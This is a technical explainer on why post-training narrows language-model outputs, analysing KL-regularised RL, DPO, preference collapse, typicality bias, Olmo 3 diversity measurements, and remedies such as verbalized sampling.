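When β is small, the KL penalty does little to discourage a model from narrowing its answers. Suppose the reference model gives ten names for a filly with equal probability. A model that always gives the same one of these names has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 10, or about 2.3. At β = 0.01 the penalty is 0.023, so settling on one name improves the objective if it raises the average reward by more than that.

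### The best possible distribution

The two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β))]

The products π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The objective J equals β · ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. Training can't change Z, and KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Under π*, each response's probability is its reference probability times exp(R(y)/β), divided by Z so that the probabilities sum to 1.

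*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all the probability on the response with the highest reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, base their analysis on the ratio between two responses. Z cancels, which leaves

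π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β)

For a fixed difference in reward, the optimum favors the higher-reward answer by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to suggest Silver Mist and Oolong, and the rewards are 1.0 and 0.9. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes Silver Mist exp(1), or about 2.7, times as likely as Oolong. At β = 0.01, the ratio is exp(10), or about 22,000. At β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, it is exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10^43.

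Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.01 is small only in relation to the spread of the rewards. The usual way of training reward models gives that spread a meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(y₁) − R(y₂))))

On this scale, a difference of 0.1 means 52.5% of annotators prefer Silver Mist and 47.5% prefer Oolong. A split that a small survey could easily miss therefore becomes odds of 22,000 to 1.

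The same ratio holds for equivalence classes if every wording of an answer earns the same reward, because the reference probabilities of the wordings add up. The formula can therefore describe a loss of distinct answers as well as phrasings.

### Equally good answers

When two responses have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model, whatever the value of β. Such ties are normal in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer scores 1 and every wrong answer scores 0.

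Suppose the reference model gives a common correct answer 45% of the time, a rare correct answer 3% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If β is small, the optimal policy gives almost no probability to wrong answers, and the correct ones rise to about 94% and 6%. Both correct answers roughly double in probability, so the common one is still 15 times as likely as the rare one, and lowering β further doesn't change that ratio.

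When answers differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which difference matters more. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with two good answers, with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where the reference model is about 6.7 times as likely to give the lower-scoring one. At the optimum, the two are equally likely when β = 0.132. At 0.15 the lower-scoring answer is still slightly more likely, and at 0.10 the higher-scoring one is 1.8 times as likely. At 0.01 the lower-scoring answer has almost no probability.

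### Is the objective to blame?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that successful training produces collapse under common settings. Better data, more computing power or a better optimiser would bring the model closer to a target distribution that is itself narrow. Their remedy, MARA, therefore changes the rewards.

If every response earns the same reward, the optimum is the reference model, with all its variety. A very large β keeps the optimum close to the reference model, preserving its bad answers as well as its variety. Small differences in reward cause collapse only if β is low relative to those differences and the reward model gives different scores to answers of similar merit.

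GX-Chen and colleagues also define variety strictly, counting a distribution as multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. When rewards are equal, the optimum fails that standard whenever the reference model makes some good answers much more likely than others. In that case the objective has kept an imbalance from earlier training, without removing any variety among the good answers.

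*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof uses the same formula and correctly shows that the optimum gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. But a response with a probability of 1 in 22,000 meets that condition, and a user who asks ten times will almost certainly not see it.

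GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to pick 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the answer was formatted correctly. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start.

This result only partly fits the theory. When 1 and 2 have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities, so a run that starts with some of each should end with some of each. Any run that settled on 2 even reversed the reference model's ranking of the two answers. Something in the training process must have narrowed the distribution more than the objective required.

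GX-Chen and colleagues found much less collapse in a second experiment, in which they trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts with a reward model and tested it on NoveltyBench's curated prompts. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 before training to 3.96 with GRPO and 3.88 with RLOO, two standard algorithms. Both changes are well within the standard errors of about 0.25. Mean embedding distance fell a little more clearly, from 0.22 to 0.19. The starting model was already a chat model, so earlier tuning may have removed much of its variety, and three passes through 10,000 prompts may have left it far from the optimum. The formula describes the result of training for long enough, and real runs usually stop earlier.

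### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in the objective is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the model in training. The forward KL divergence averages over responses from the reference model:

forward KL = Σ π_ref(y) · ln(π_ref(y)/π(y))

Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. If someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both. This suggests that simply replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward KL penalty could cure mode collapse.

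GX-Chen and colleagues object that the textbook contrast comes from models too simple to match their target. A language model is flexible enough to represent both peaks, so either divergence can lead it to a two-peaked target if the objective defines one. With a forward KL penalty, the optimum is

π_fwd(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two responses with equal rewards again keep the reference model's ratio, so forward KL does no more than reverse KL to raise a rare good answer relative to a common one. With unequal rewards, the better response still gains as β falls.

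It gains far more slowly, however. For two responses with equal reference probabilities and rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the formulas give these ratios:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 200 |

Suppose a model is equally likely to give any of ten names before tuning, and one name has a reward of 1.0 while the other nine have 0.9. At β = 0.01, the top name gets 99.96% of the probability after tuning with reverse KL, and 91% with forward KL. A user who asked ten times would have a 0.4% chance of seeing at least one other name with reverse KL, and about a 61% chance with forward KL. Forward KL still concentrates the answers, but by GX-Chen and colleagues' own formulas, it can do so much less than reverse KL.

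*The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) makes the opposing case, arguing that reverse KL narrows models trained with verifiable rewards. Li et al. instead use forward KL and a related measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, to keep the model rehearsing what it could do before. In their tests on mathematics and database queries, this raised both the success rate of single attempts and the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. The result is compatible with the formula, because a model can improve in this way by keeping solutions it already had, without making its rare solutions more likely relative to its common ones.

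The forward and reverse KL labels are also unreliable in practice. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO may have accidentally estimated forward KL when its designers intended reverse KL.

### How training favours common answers

The path of training can narrow answers even where the optimum doesn't. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a model that chooses among a few outcomes and learns by plain gradient ascent on the average reward, with no KL penalty. The model stores a score, or logit, for each outcome and turns the scores into probabilities. If p_i is the probability of outcome i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average, then the log ratio of two outcomes changes at the rate

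d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i · a_i − p_j · a_j

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by the outcome's current probability, because the model is trained only on outcomes it produces. If two outcomes are equally good, the more common one therefore receives the larger update, which makes it more common and its next update even larger.

Suppose two equally good answers start at 30% and 20%, and a bad one at 50%. According to this equation, when the bad answer has fallen to 1%, the good ones are at about 82% and 17%. When it reaches 0.1%, they are at 93% and 7%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the ratio between them at three to two. This feedback could explain why the runs in the 1-or-2 experiment ended on a single number, since the low values of β there would have weakened it only slightly.

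Sinha and colleagues claim more than the equation supports. They say that collapse doesn't depend on unequal rewards, but if all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and nothing changes, so the loop needs some worse outcomes to start. In their abstract, they also call collapse independent of the optimisation algorithm, but the theorem covers only one way of updating the scores. An update that added each advantage directly to its score would not change the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers. They present the drift as unaffected by KL regularisation, but later acknowledge that a KL penalty opposes it. The argument applies most directly to training without a penalty, such as the last stage of Olmo 3.

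They illustrate the loop with a grid on which two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. A policy trained with GRPO reached both early in training but ended up going to the first nearly 100% of the time, despite a bonus for randomness. An answer that a model can phrase in many ways might have a similar advantage over one it can phrase in only a few.

Inverse probability scaling counters this concentration by dividing each reward by the frequency of its outcome in the current batch. Outcomes then settle at probabilities proportional to their rewards. On three puzzles with many valid solutions, Gemma 3 4B recovered 44%, 90% and 61% of the solutions after this training, compared with 16%, 32% and 10% after ordinary GRPO. The correction helped, but without the model's scores before training, we can't tell how much variety GRPO had removed. Frequencies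 are also harder to count for stories than for puzzle solutions, because stories would first need sorting into equivalence classes.

### Preference collapse

If a model's answers are to represent people's preferences, a natural target is to give each answer in proportion to the share of people who prefer it. The usual objective misses this target. Slocum and colleagues combine the Bradley–Terry model with the optimum for two possible responses. If a share p of annotators prefers response y, then

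π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, optimizing the preference-tuning objective raises the share of annotators who prefer each response to the tenth power. If 80% of them prefer one of two responses, and the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal model gives the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. It would give that response 80% of the time only at β = 1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model practically ignores minority preferences. They trace it to the reference model, and show that it can happen even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Suppose that, for their prompt "Please suggest a drink", 70% of people prefer coffee and 30% prefer tea, while the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time.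 At β = 1, the optimal model reproduces the reference model's bias and suggests tea about 98% of the time. At β = 0.1, it exaggerates the majority preference and suggests coffee about 98% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that replacing reverse KL with other measures from the same family doesn't remove the reference model's influence. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses "preference collapse" in a different sense, to mean the result of training without any penalty. Xiao and colleagues discuss that case too. If 51% of annotators prefer one response, a model that only maximises reward will always give it.

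Xiao and colleagues tested whether reference models are lopsided enough for this to matter by drawing two responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, both now old. The reference models usually assigned nearly all of the pair's combined probability to one response, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may be the reason, since a response's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the test exaggerates the problem for users, who care more about what an answer recommends than its exact wording. Any particular long recommendation of tea is less probable than a short one, but there are many more possible long ones.

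### One reward for people who disagree

A reward model gives each response a single number, which can't distinguish between different kinds of disagreement. If 60% of annotators choose Oolong over Teazle, the annotators may be two groups with firm and opposite tastes, or they may all slightly prefer Oolong but choose inconsistently. Both cases produce the same difference in reward and so the same optimum.

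Averaging over groups can also favour an answer that is nobody's first choice. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats on each ballot. Suppose half the annotators rank four names in the order Oolong, Silver Mist, Greg, Teazle, and the other half rank them Teazle, Silver Mist, Greg, Oolong. Silver Mist wins two thirds of its comparisons, while Oolong and Teazle each win half of theirs.

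If annotators compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives Silver Mist a reward about 0.53 higher than Oolong or Teazle. With a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, the optimal model then suggests Silver Mist, everyone's second choice, 99% of the time. A model that alternated between Oolong and Teazle would instead give each person their favourite half the time and their least favourite the other half.

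*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that no single reward function can represent a population whose members' reward functions differ, so RLHF and DPO both fit a model that can't reproduce the data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes learning several reward functions instead and tuning a separate model for each.

Some disagreement comes from error, however, and exaggerating the majority view is useful in those cases. If 80% of annotators pick the correct answer to a factual question and 20% misread it, a model should not answer wrongly 20% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report that annotators disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed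 the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The formula exaggerates the majority view whether people disagree because of error or taste, so a developer needs some idea of which is more common to choose a sensible β.

Slocum and colleagues extend the argument to choices people hardly care about, such as which of two synonyms to use, and say the optimum would pick one nearly all the time. This doesn't hold when preferences are split exactly evenly, because the optimum then keeps the reference model's ratio. But a 52 to 48 split becomes odds of about 3,000 to 1 at β = 0.01, and any small error in the reward model has the same effect as a real preference.

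### Where DPO differs

In theory, DPO leads to the same optimum as RLHF. Rearranging the formula for π* expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

R(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Only differences in reward matter in the Bradley–Terry model, so Z cancels again. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β · [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))])

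where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). If the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons cover all the possible responses, the best solution is π*, with the same powers of p.

Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and doesn't sample from the model as it changes, so the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe doesn't arise in the same way. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses in a pair, so both can lose probability if the rejected one loses more, and the loss doesn't determine which other responses gain it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the implied reward is poorly calibrated for responses that the reference model rarely gives, which matter most for variety.

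*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) discusses how the quality of a model's responses can decline as training continues, another problem that both kinds of alignment method share. DPO is vulnerable to one form of this decline when each pair has only one label. The data then show a 100% preference for the chosen response, and the loss keeps falling as the model moves the two probabilities further apart, whatever the value of β. At the start of training, a choice between two names that are about equally good, such as Oolong and Teazle, pushes the two probabilities apart exactly as strongly as a choice between a good name and gibberish.

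## What the training data contribute, and where in training variety is lost

At the optimum of preference tuning, two answers with the same reward have the same relative probability as in the reference model. But the rewards come from people's judgements. If annotators favour familiar text, the more familiar of two equally good answers will earn a higher reward, and the objective will amplify the difference.

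### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of mode collapse. (They are a different team from NoveltyBench's.) They draw on psychology: people tend to like what they have met before, and they tend to find text truer and better when it is easy to process. To put the bias into a formula, they measure how typical a response is by its log probability under the reference model and add a multiple of that to the reward:

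R(y) = R_true(y) + α · ln π_ref(y)

R_true is the real usefulness of the response, and α is the strength of the bias. Since exp(α · ln π_ref(y)/β) equals π_ref(y)^(α/β), the formula for the optimum becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(R_true(y)/β)

The last factor is constant among equally useful answers, so tuning raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose the reference model suggests Silver Mist twice as often as Oolong, and both names are equally good. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the power is 6, and odds of 2 to 1 become 64 to 1. If these were the only two names, someone who asked ten times would have a 98% chance of seeing Oolong at least once before tuning and a 14% chance afterwards. The effect is like lowering the temperature to 1/6, but it applies to whole responses instead of single tokens.

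The bias is in the judgements the reward model learns from, so making that model more accurate would not help. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more judgements would not help either.

The formula also favours answers that have one standard wording. Suppose the reference model gives each of two answers half the time, but always phrases the first the same way and spreads the second evenly over ten phrasings. Raising each phrasing's probability to the sixth power makes the single phrasing 100,000 times as likely as the other ten combined.

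π_ref stands for two models. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measure typicality with a base model, whereas tuning usually penalises KL divergence from the model after SFT. If the two differ, the base model's probabilities are raised to the power α/β and the SFT model's to the power 1. Tuning then favours answers that are likely under the base model, but only among those the SFT model still produces.

### How strong the bias is

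To estimate α, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings of each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fitted

P(i rated more helpful than j) = σ(α · (ℓ_i − ℓ_j))

where ℓ is a response's average log probability per token under a base model, and σ is the function that appears in the DPO loss. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating. With all 28,283 pairs and a correction for differences in correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

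These values are on a different scale from the 0.5 in the example, because the formula for the optimum uses the log probability of the whole response and the regression used the average per token. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.057, and odds of 2 to 1 become only 2.1 to 1. For names of three tokens, the power would be 2.9 and the odds about 7 to 1, but a coefficient fitted to HelpSteer's responses may not apply to single names.

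The bias could still push models considerably towards typical text, although the estimate doesn't support the sixth power. An increase of one standard deviation in typicality raises the reward by about 0.35, which at β = 0.1 multiplies a response's odds by exp(3.5), or about 33.

The estimate of α may also be too high. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and a base model probably gives garbled text a low probability, just as annotators give it a low rating. Part of α would then reflect a legitimate preference for good writing. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a test of whether a judge likes novelty has to hold value fixed, and matching on correctness does this only partly.

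Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested five base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The models assigned the preferred response a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs, against 50% by chance. This comparison doesn't control for quality, and the annotator for one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, was GPT-4. Larger base models matched the annotators' preferences more often, which fits typicality bias but would also happen if larger models were better at recognising good text.

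AI judges could reduce variety further with each generation of models if tuning narrowed their preferences as well as their writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* reports that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but hardly increased its preference for predictable text when it acted as a judge.

Annotators' choices therefore correlate with typicality, and the algebra shows what effect such a preference would have. Neither result measures how much of the collapse in real models comes from that preference.

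### Stage by stage through Olmo 3

Typicality bias can act directly only where training uses preference judgements, so it matters how much variety a model still has at that point. Karouzos and colleagues measured this in the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers released three lines of models:

- The Think line went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.
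- The Instruct line went through the same three stages, but its SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including three GPT models, without written reasoning.
- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or training lengths.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks at a temperature of 0.6. They removed any written reasoning and measured the mean embedding distance between the final answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

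| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | −38 | −23 | −5 | −7 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 0 |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | −56 | −7 | +9 | −47 | −15 | −2 | −24 |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | −65 | −11 | −1 | −5 |
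| Varied user requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | −61 | −2 | −1 | −11 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | +11 | −20 | −53 | −1 | −29 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −66 | −13 | 0 | −8 | −48 | −12 | −1 |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | −39 | +21 | −37 | −5 |

On average, nearly all of the Think line's loss of variety happened at SFT, while the Instruct line lost variety at both SFT and DPO. The contrast is much weaker for open-ended requests. On stories, general instructions, contested topics and varied user requests, the Instruct line lost an average of 56 points at SFT and 9 at DPO. Its large average loss at DPO came mainly from summaries, TruthfulQA and some of the mathematics and code tasks.

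So on the requests most like NoveltyBench's, both lines had lost most of their variety before any training on preference pairs. Typicality bias could still have entered indirectly, because some of the SFT examples came from GPT models that had themselves been preference-tuned.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steeper loss in the Think line to its two teachers, whose answers resemble each other. The comparison can't isolate that factor, because the two SFT datasets also differ in content and format, and the two lines started from different models. SFT for the Instruct line began with the Think model after its own SFT, so the 38% loss in the table is the net result of two rounds. Diversity fell to 38% of the base model's level after the Think SFT, rose to 62% after the Instruct SFT, then fell to 39% and 34% over the next two stages.

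SFT on the Instruct data therefore added 24 points of variety to a model that had already collapsed. This is arguably more informative than the intended comparison, because it shows that SFT can widen a response distribution. Skobelev and colleagues similarly concluded that SFT can raise or lower diversity toward its target, depending on the model and the data.

The two lines finish close together, at 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much remains at the end. However, the Instruct line started from the Think model's weights, drew its DPO prompts from the same pool and used the same method of reinforcement learning, so the similar endings may just reflect that overlap in training.

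RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but most of its versions also performed much like the base model. Their stories won only about half of the comparisons with the base model's, and they solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. However, one version trained for longer on code raised its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 1.6% to 66.5% with no fall in embedding distance. Reinforcement learning did narrow the answers of the Instruct line, which lost 37 points of diversity on GSM8K at that stage, as one would expect from the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe.

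*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites a study by Liu that found a different pattern, in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. Liu's evidence includes TruthfulQA, where the Instruct line of Olmo 3 shows the same pattern, losing 8 points at SFT and 48 at DPO. The Think line lost 66 points at SFT on the same questions, so the two studies may disagree only because their models learned from different data.

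### Why imitation narrows answers

SFT trains a model to predict its examples, including their choice of content. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, separate the content of a response, z, from its wording:

p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) · Q(y | x, z), summed over z

R might be the probability that a story is about a lighthouse, and Q the probability of a particular text given that subject. Developers want SFT to improve Q, but ordinary SFT also shifts R towards the subjects in the examples. If the examples cover few subjects, the model's stories will too.

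Two of their findings support this account. The better a model predicted held-out SFT examples, the less varied its stories were, and adding more training examples reduced variety further. In official Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, variety increased with size among base models but decreased with size among chat models. Larger models can fit a narrow dataset more closely, which may be why variety often falls with size on NoveltyBench.

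Springer and colleagues then trained base models on documents that began with short annotations, such as the topic and the people involved. During SFT, they annotated the example responses too, but did not train the model to predict the annotations. The model thus learned how to write a response on a given subject without learning how often each subject came up in the SFT data. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the diversity gap with the base model, and more SFT examples no longer reduced variety. The annotated models also had different pretraining, so the control is imperfect, but the result is strong evidence that SFT narrows answers by teaching the model to favor the content that is common in its examples.

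### Written reasoning and chat templates

Think models reason in writing before they answer, and this format might also constrain their answers. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the models would answer directly. They conclude that this restored no diversity on any task, and most of their figures support that conclusion. For the final Think model, mean embedding distance rose from 0.051 to 0.052 on GSM8K and from 0.091 to 0.102 on contested topics.

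Summaries of Reddit posts are an exception, as the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But these summaries beat human-written reference summaries in only 13% of comparisons, down from 38%, so much of the added variety probably consists of bad summaries. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that switching reasoning on did not change the pattern of frequently used character names in stories by 20 models.

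Chat templates have a clearer effect. A template is the fixed set of markers that separates the user's text from the model's answer. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five small chat models the same requests with and without their templates. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled the mean embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. When a model was asked for random news, its headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

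Replacing the markers with meaningless ones recovered little of the variety. Even the plain words "user" and "assistant" around a request reduced it.

SFT rarely includes requests without a chat template, so removing the template from a prompt may simply make a chat model behave more like a base model. Yun and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same examples with and without a template. On the short-story task, the model trained with the template scored 0.36 for diversity when the prompt included the template and 0.47 when it didn't. The model trained without a template scored only 0.40, so most of the gain on this task came from the mismatch between training and use. On another story task, about 80% of the gain remained when the model was trained without a template.

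The mismatch also lowered quality. Removing the template cut accuracy on GSM8K from 39% to 24%, while the model trained without one reached 44%. A template therefore isn't necessary for good answers, but a model trained with one may perform badly without it.

This is compatible with Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that the collapse lies in the model's weights. A response distribution is specific to the exact prompt, including its template, so the same weights can produce a narrow distribution for a chat prompt and a broader one for bare text.

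### Lighthouse keepers named Elias

Stories make it easier to examine the training data directly, because their stock elements are easy to search for. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using five versions of the request "Write a story". At least one of just 11 words, including "Elias", "Elara", "clockmaker" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and more than half mentioned a lighthouse.

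They then searched contemporary novels and the public training data of Olmo 3 for the same words. The table gives occurrences per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Fiction in pretraining data | Fiction in post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

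The two names are much more common in the post-training data than in novels, but far less common than in the models' stories. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 contain any of the 11 words. The share rises from 3.0% of the stories used for SFT to 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data can't explain the pattern. They suggest, but don't test, that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

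The overall frequency may be the wrong figure, though, because many of the training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, where a character named Elias would be out of place. The stock words could still be common among the few training examples that answer a bare request for a story. Hamilton and Mimno do report that the lighthouse stories cluster in generic fiction. For DPO, they counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories mention lighthouses just as often, DPO would do little to make lighthouses more likely in the model's stories.

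Hamilton and Mimno found documents that contain the words, but they did not retrain a model without those documents. Mozo Quesada and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe this work as tracing the pattern to its source documents.

The names are also hard to explain by typicality bias. If annotators favoured text that is typical of a base model's output, we would expect tuned models to use names that are common in the base model's training text, but "Elara" is almost absent from it. The bias could amplify such a name only if the base model already tended to produce it for this particular request, or if SFT had made it typical first.

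### Data or objective

For open-ended requests in Olmo 3, the data seem to explain more of the lost variety. Most of it disappeared during SFT, which only imitates examples, and a second round on broader examples restored some of it. Springer and colleagues largely prevented the loss by stopping the model from learning the examples' choice of content. But a narrow dataset can't by itself explain why words found in 4% of the training stories appear in 88% of the generated ones. Something must amplify them, plausibly the preference-tuning objective, which turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

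Separating the two properly would require training runs that start from the same base model and combine several SFT datasets with several preference datasets and values of β. The resulting models would need to be similar in quality, or the comparison would have the same problem as the one with RL-Zero.

A developer could test whether typicality bias reduces variety by tuning a model on preference pairs in which the preferred response is, on average, no more typical than the rejected one. If the bias does reduce variety, this model should keep more of it than one tuned on ordinary pairs, and the difference should grow as β falls.

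To test where the stories get the name "Elias", someone could replace it throughout the post-training data with a name that no model favours and train Olmo 3 again. If the new model gave its lighthouse keepers the substitute name, the habit would come from the few post-training documents that had contained "Elias". If the model still used "Elias", the name would have to come from the base model.

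## Recovering variety through prompts, decoding and training

A chat model that suggests the same name for a filly ten times may have lost the other names, or it may still have them but fail to sample them. A prompt or a change to the sampling step can bring out answers the model still has, but only further training or a second model can supply the lost ones.

Almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero, so the practical test of whether tuning has removed an answer is whether any reasonable prompt still produces it. A single success proves that the model can produce the answer, but a failure may only mean that the prompt was the wrong one. In-context regeneration showed that tuning doesn't erase everything, but it doesn't help when different users each ask only once.

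### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

Tuned models can often describe how answers should be distributed without being able to produce answers in those proportions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a target, such as A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and asked for one draw in each of 200 separate calls. GPT-4o returned A every time. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 0.70 and 0.30.

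They measured the error as total variation distance:

TV = ½ · Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

Here p(a) is the target share of answer a and q(a) is its observed share. A perfect match scores 0, and choosing A every time in this example scores 0.3. Over five tasks of this kind, plain requests for one draw had an average error of 0.52. Seven other instructions, including worked examples, a warning about the bias and step-by-step reasoning, reduced it to 0.43 at best. Requests for a description averaged 0.03.

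That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has just read the target can just repeat it. A test on opinion surveys is more informative because the model had no target to copy. Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents usually give the model a series of personas and pool its answers. With 100 personas per question, GPT-4o's pooled answers had a distance of 0.46 from the real results on 100 Pew Research Center questions, and personas copied from real respondents did no better. When Jang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4o how the public would answer, the distance was 0.22. The model must therefore have contained more information about the spread of opinion than its separate answers reflected.

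Tuning seems to cause much of the problem. The base models of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were on average about 0.2 from stated targets, while their chat versions were 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54 away, respectively. Jang and colleagues also applied different fractions of the weight change that turns the Qwen base model into the chat model. The distance rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125% of it.

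These results fit a model that has kept the alternatives but no longer spreads its answers over them. But they mostly concern choices among a few listed options, and a model that can predict how Americans answer a survey question may not be able to produce fifty good plots for a story.

### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling turns the ability to describe a distribution into a way of getting varied answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who proposed it as a remedy for the effects of typicality bias, replace a request for one response with the following procedure:

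1. Ask the model for five responses to the request, each with a numerical probability.
2. Tell it to sample them at random from the full distribution, or only from the tails, for instance from responses with a probability below 0.10.
3. Use all five responses, or have a program pick one, either at random or in proportion to the stated probabilities. Repeat the call if more are needed.

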